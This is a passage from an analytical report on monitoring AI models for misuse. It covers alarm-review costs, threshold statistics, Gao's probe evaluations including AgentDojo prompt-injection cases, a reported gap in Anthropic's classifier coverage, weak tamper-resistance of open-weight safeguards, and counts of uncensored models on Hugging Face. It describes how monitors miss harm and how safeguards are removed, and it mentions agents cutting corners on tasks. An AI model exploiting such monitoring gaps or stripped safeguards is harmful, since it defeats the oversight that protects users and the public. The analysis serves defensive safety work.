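If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the 5,090 alarms take about 850 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. At $50 an hour, the review costs more than $42,000. If a text monitor costs $1 per million tokens and the average exchange has 2,000 tokens, having it read all 10 million exchanges would cost $20,000, less than half as much as the human review. A provider in this position would gain more from fewer false alarms than from a cheaper first stage.

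An automated investigation between the monitor and the reviewers helps a lot. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, the reviewers receive 81 real alarms and 250 false ones. About one alarm in four is then real, and reviewing them all takes 55 hours. However, the investigation also dismisses nine real alarms, so nine more harmful exchanges go unaddressed.

Reviewing alarms can't reveal the harmful exchanges that the monitor missed, so the provider also has to review exchanges that raised no alarm. Suppose it reviews a random 5% of them, or about 500,000. The sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10 harmful exchanges that the monitor missed. If the reviewers found none, the monitor could still have missed as many as 58, because a 5% sample would include none of the 58 about one time in 20. The monitor's recall would then be 90 out of 148,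 or 61%, instead of 90%.

Random review is therefore a poor way to measure recall when harm is this rare, unless a provider reviews a very large share of its traffic. It works better for common problems. If agents cut corners in one task in a hundred and the monitor misses half of these, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged tasks would contain about five missed cases. For rare and serious misuse, a provider has to rely on planted test cases and red-teaming, which show only how the monitor handles attacks that somebody thought of.

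### Choosing a threshold that holds in use

All of these calculations assume that the provider knows its false-positive rate. Gao examined how safe this assumption is and found that good rankings often did not lead to dependable alarms. The evidence did not meet Gao's full standard for an alarm policy (a score, a rule for combining scores, a threshold and the action that follows) in any of the four settings studied.

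One difficulty is deciding what to count. A probe may check an agent hundreds of times during one task, but a false alarm at any of these points can stop the task or send it to a reviewer. If each check has a false-positive rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over 10 checks and 64% over 20. Even at 0.05% per check, an agent that goes through 200 checks has about a 9.5% chance of triggering a false alarm. To keep the rate for the whole task at 0.05%, the provider would need a rate of about one in 400,000 per check.

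Real checks are not independent. If a harmless feature of a task sets off the probe, it will often do so again at the next step, so a few tasks account for most of the false alarms. Without knowing how strongly the checks are related, we can say only that the false-alarm rate for the 200-check task lies between 0.05% and 10%. The provider should therefore measure false alarms on whole tasks. Alfano and colleagues, for example, reported separate false-alarm rates for the Iris probe on chunks of a session and on whole sessions.

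Another difficulty is having enough harmless examples to set a strict threshold. Suppose a provider scores m harmless tasks and puts the threshold at the highest score. The danger is that the sample happened to contain no high-scoring tasks. If a share α of all harmless tasks score above the threshold, then all m tasks in the sample came from the remaining 1 − α, and the chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the provider needs

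m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

The table shows the smallest sample that satisfies this for several false-positive rates.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These are minimum numbers. A threshold at the highest score may be so strict that the monitor catches little. At a 5% limit, using the second-highest score instead requires 93 tasks. The tasks also have to be independent, so 6,000 exchanges from a few dozen customers would not be enough for the last row. A large provider can easily collect this much traffic, although it has to make sure that the examples are harmless. A company with a new product and few users may be unable to collect enough.

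Gao had this problem with a benchmark for agents that use websites. The benchmark had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 required for even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao recorded that the data could not support a threshold, rather than reporting a false-positive rate of zero, which would have made the monitor look excellent.

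Even a large sample doesn't help if the traffic changes afterwards. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return planted instructions to an agent, Gao set thresholds that should have kept false alarms to 10%. On the test data, the false alarm rates were 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20.0% for a monitor that combined activations with text. A second activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. A monitor that detects a few percent of such cases could miss all 38 by chance, but one that detects more than 8% probably wouldn't.

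The AgentDojo test was harsher than ordinary use because Gao had the agent attempt each task ten times and counted a false alarm on any safe attempt. Most deployed agents attempt a task once. The result is more a warning about thresholds than an estimate of how probes perform in general. The combined monitors did much better in Gao's tests on high-stakes conversations and refusals.

False alarms can also fall unfairly on one group even when the average rate is acceptable. If security researchers produce 1% of a service's traffic, the monitor wrongly flags 5% of it, and nobody else gets a false alarm, the overall false-positive rate is only 0.05%. Gao notes that a provider may want to limit the rate for the worst-affected group instead. That requires a separate sample of harmless cases for each group.

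How strict the threshold should be depends on what a missed case costs compared with a false alarm. Gao writes the choice as finding the threshold t that maximises

b·R₁(t) − c·R₀(t) − C(t)

where R₁ is the rate of detection, R₀ the rate of false alarms, b and c the benefit and cost attached to them, and C the cost of running the monitor. Take the earlier example with 10 million exchanges, and suppose a looser threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% and doubles the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The provider would catch five more harmful exchanges in return for 5,000 more false alarms, or 1,000 reviews for each extra catch. That could be a good bargain for requests about biological weapons, but hardly for spam.

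### Traffic that no monitor reads

A monitor also works only when it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges in that period. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

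The cause was a setting for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging. No flagged exchange reached a reviewer, and any search for one later had to go through the raw transcripts. The classifiers' accuracy made no difference, and a probe behind the same setting would have failed in the same way.

Published recall figures don't account for gaps like this one. If a monitor catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it reads, but 10% of harmful exchanges take a route it doesn't cover, it catches 85.5% of all harmful exchanges. Recall could fall much further if attackers learned about the uncovered route and switched to it.

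Probes also lose much of their cost advantage when a provider has to search old transcripts, because the model has to process every transcript again unless the provider has stored the activations. For 133 million exchanges, a small text monitor could well be cheaper.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

No monitor runs on a downloaded model unless the person holding the weights starts one, so that person doesn't need to find a gap in the monitoring. The developer can still try to build safeguards into the model that are hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported progress with a method called TAR. They wrote that a few steps of further training had removed earlier safeguards, while TAR's withstood hundreds of steps and left the model's harmless abilities intact.

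Later and broader tests are less encouraging. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of modification. It found that the current defences it examined were "largely unsuccessful under systematic stress testing". Researchers usually test a new defence against the modifications they have in mind, so testing many models against the same set of modifications gives better evidence of what a determined holder of the weights could do.

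*TamperBench* also compared base models with versions that had received further training, such as chat models. The more resistant type differed between the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, so a developer can't assume either type is safer to release and has to test its own model. The same applies to models trained against updated probes, as described in the previous section.

Because these safeguards are weak, a hosted monitor can keep a dangerous ability out of reach only for a limited time. According to *TamperBench*, the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. If a hosted model gains an ability that its provider can restrict only by monitoring, people may soon be able to download a model with the same ability and run it without a monitor. The provider's probe is still useful during those months, and for longer if developers of open-weight models decide to withhold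 that ability.

### Counting modified models

Two studies have counted the modified models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on the site. People created 42 of them in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. These models averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total.

The average is not typical, however. The tenth most downloaded model, StarChat-β, had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten together had at least 25 million. Fewer than one in a thousand of the models therefore accounted for about 14% of all downloads.

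Download counts are also a poor measure of harm. Some servers fetch a model, and add to its count, every time they start, while someone who downloads it once and misuses it for a year adds only one. The counts also leave out copies shared in other ways. StarChat-β is a coding assistant, and many of its users probably wanted help with programming. Other people choose uncensored models because they write violent fiction, study security or dislike needless refusals.

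A newer study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), searched Hugging Face for dozens of telltale terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates, and the language model GPT-5 classified 12,360 of them as related to the removal of safeguards.

| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
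| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

About two-thirds of these repositories are compressed copies, which need less memory and therefore run on cheaper computers. They outnumber the originals by more than two to one, so removing an original from the site would often leave working copies behind. The study's subtitle calls redistribution "the persistence layer" for this reason. The number of different modified models is much smaller than 12,360. GPT-5 may also have miscategorized some repositories.

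The new total is only 762 higher than the old one. If people had kept creating 872 models a month after March 2025, they would have added about 15,000 by September 2026. The small increase doesn't show that growth has almost stopped, because the studies used different search methods and definitions, and some models may have disappeared from the site. Only a repeat of the same search would show a trend.

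Hugging Face has not treated most of these models as a problem. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5% of them carried the site's "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which warns users but doesn't prevent downloads.

Software that relies on the models is somewhat better evidence of use than downloads are, because connecting a model to an application takes some work. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. This count doesn't show what people use the applications for.

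These totals also don't measure how much attackers gain from concept directions, because they include models that people modified in any way. The growth that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes began in April 2023, a year before Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction. In *TamperBench*, the modification that typically did the most damage did not depend on such a direction. Concept directions have made refusals easier to remove, but people with the weights had other ways to remove them before the refusal direction was discovered, and they still do.
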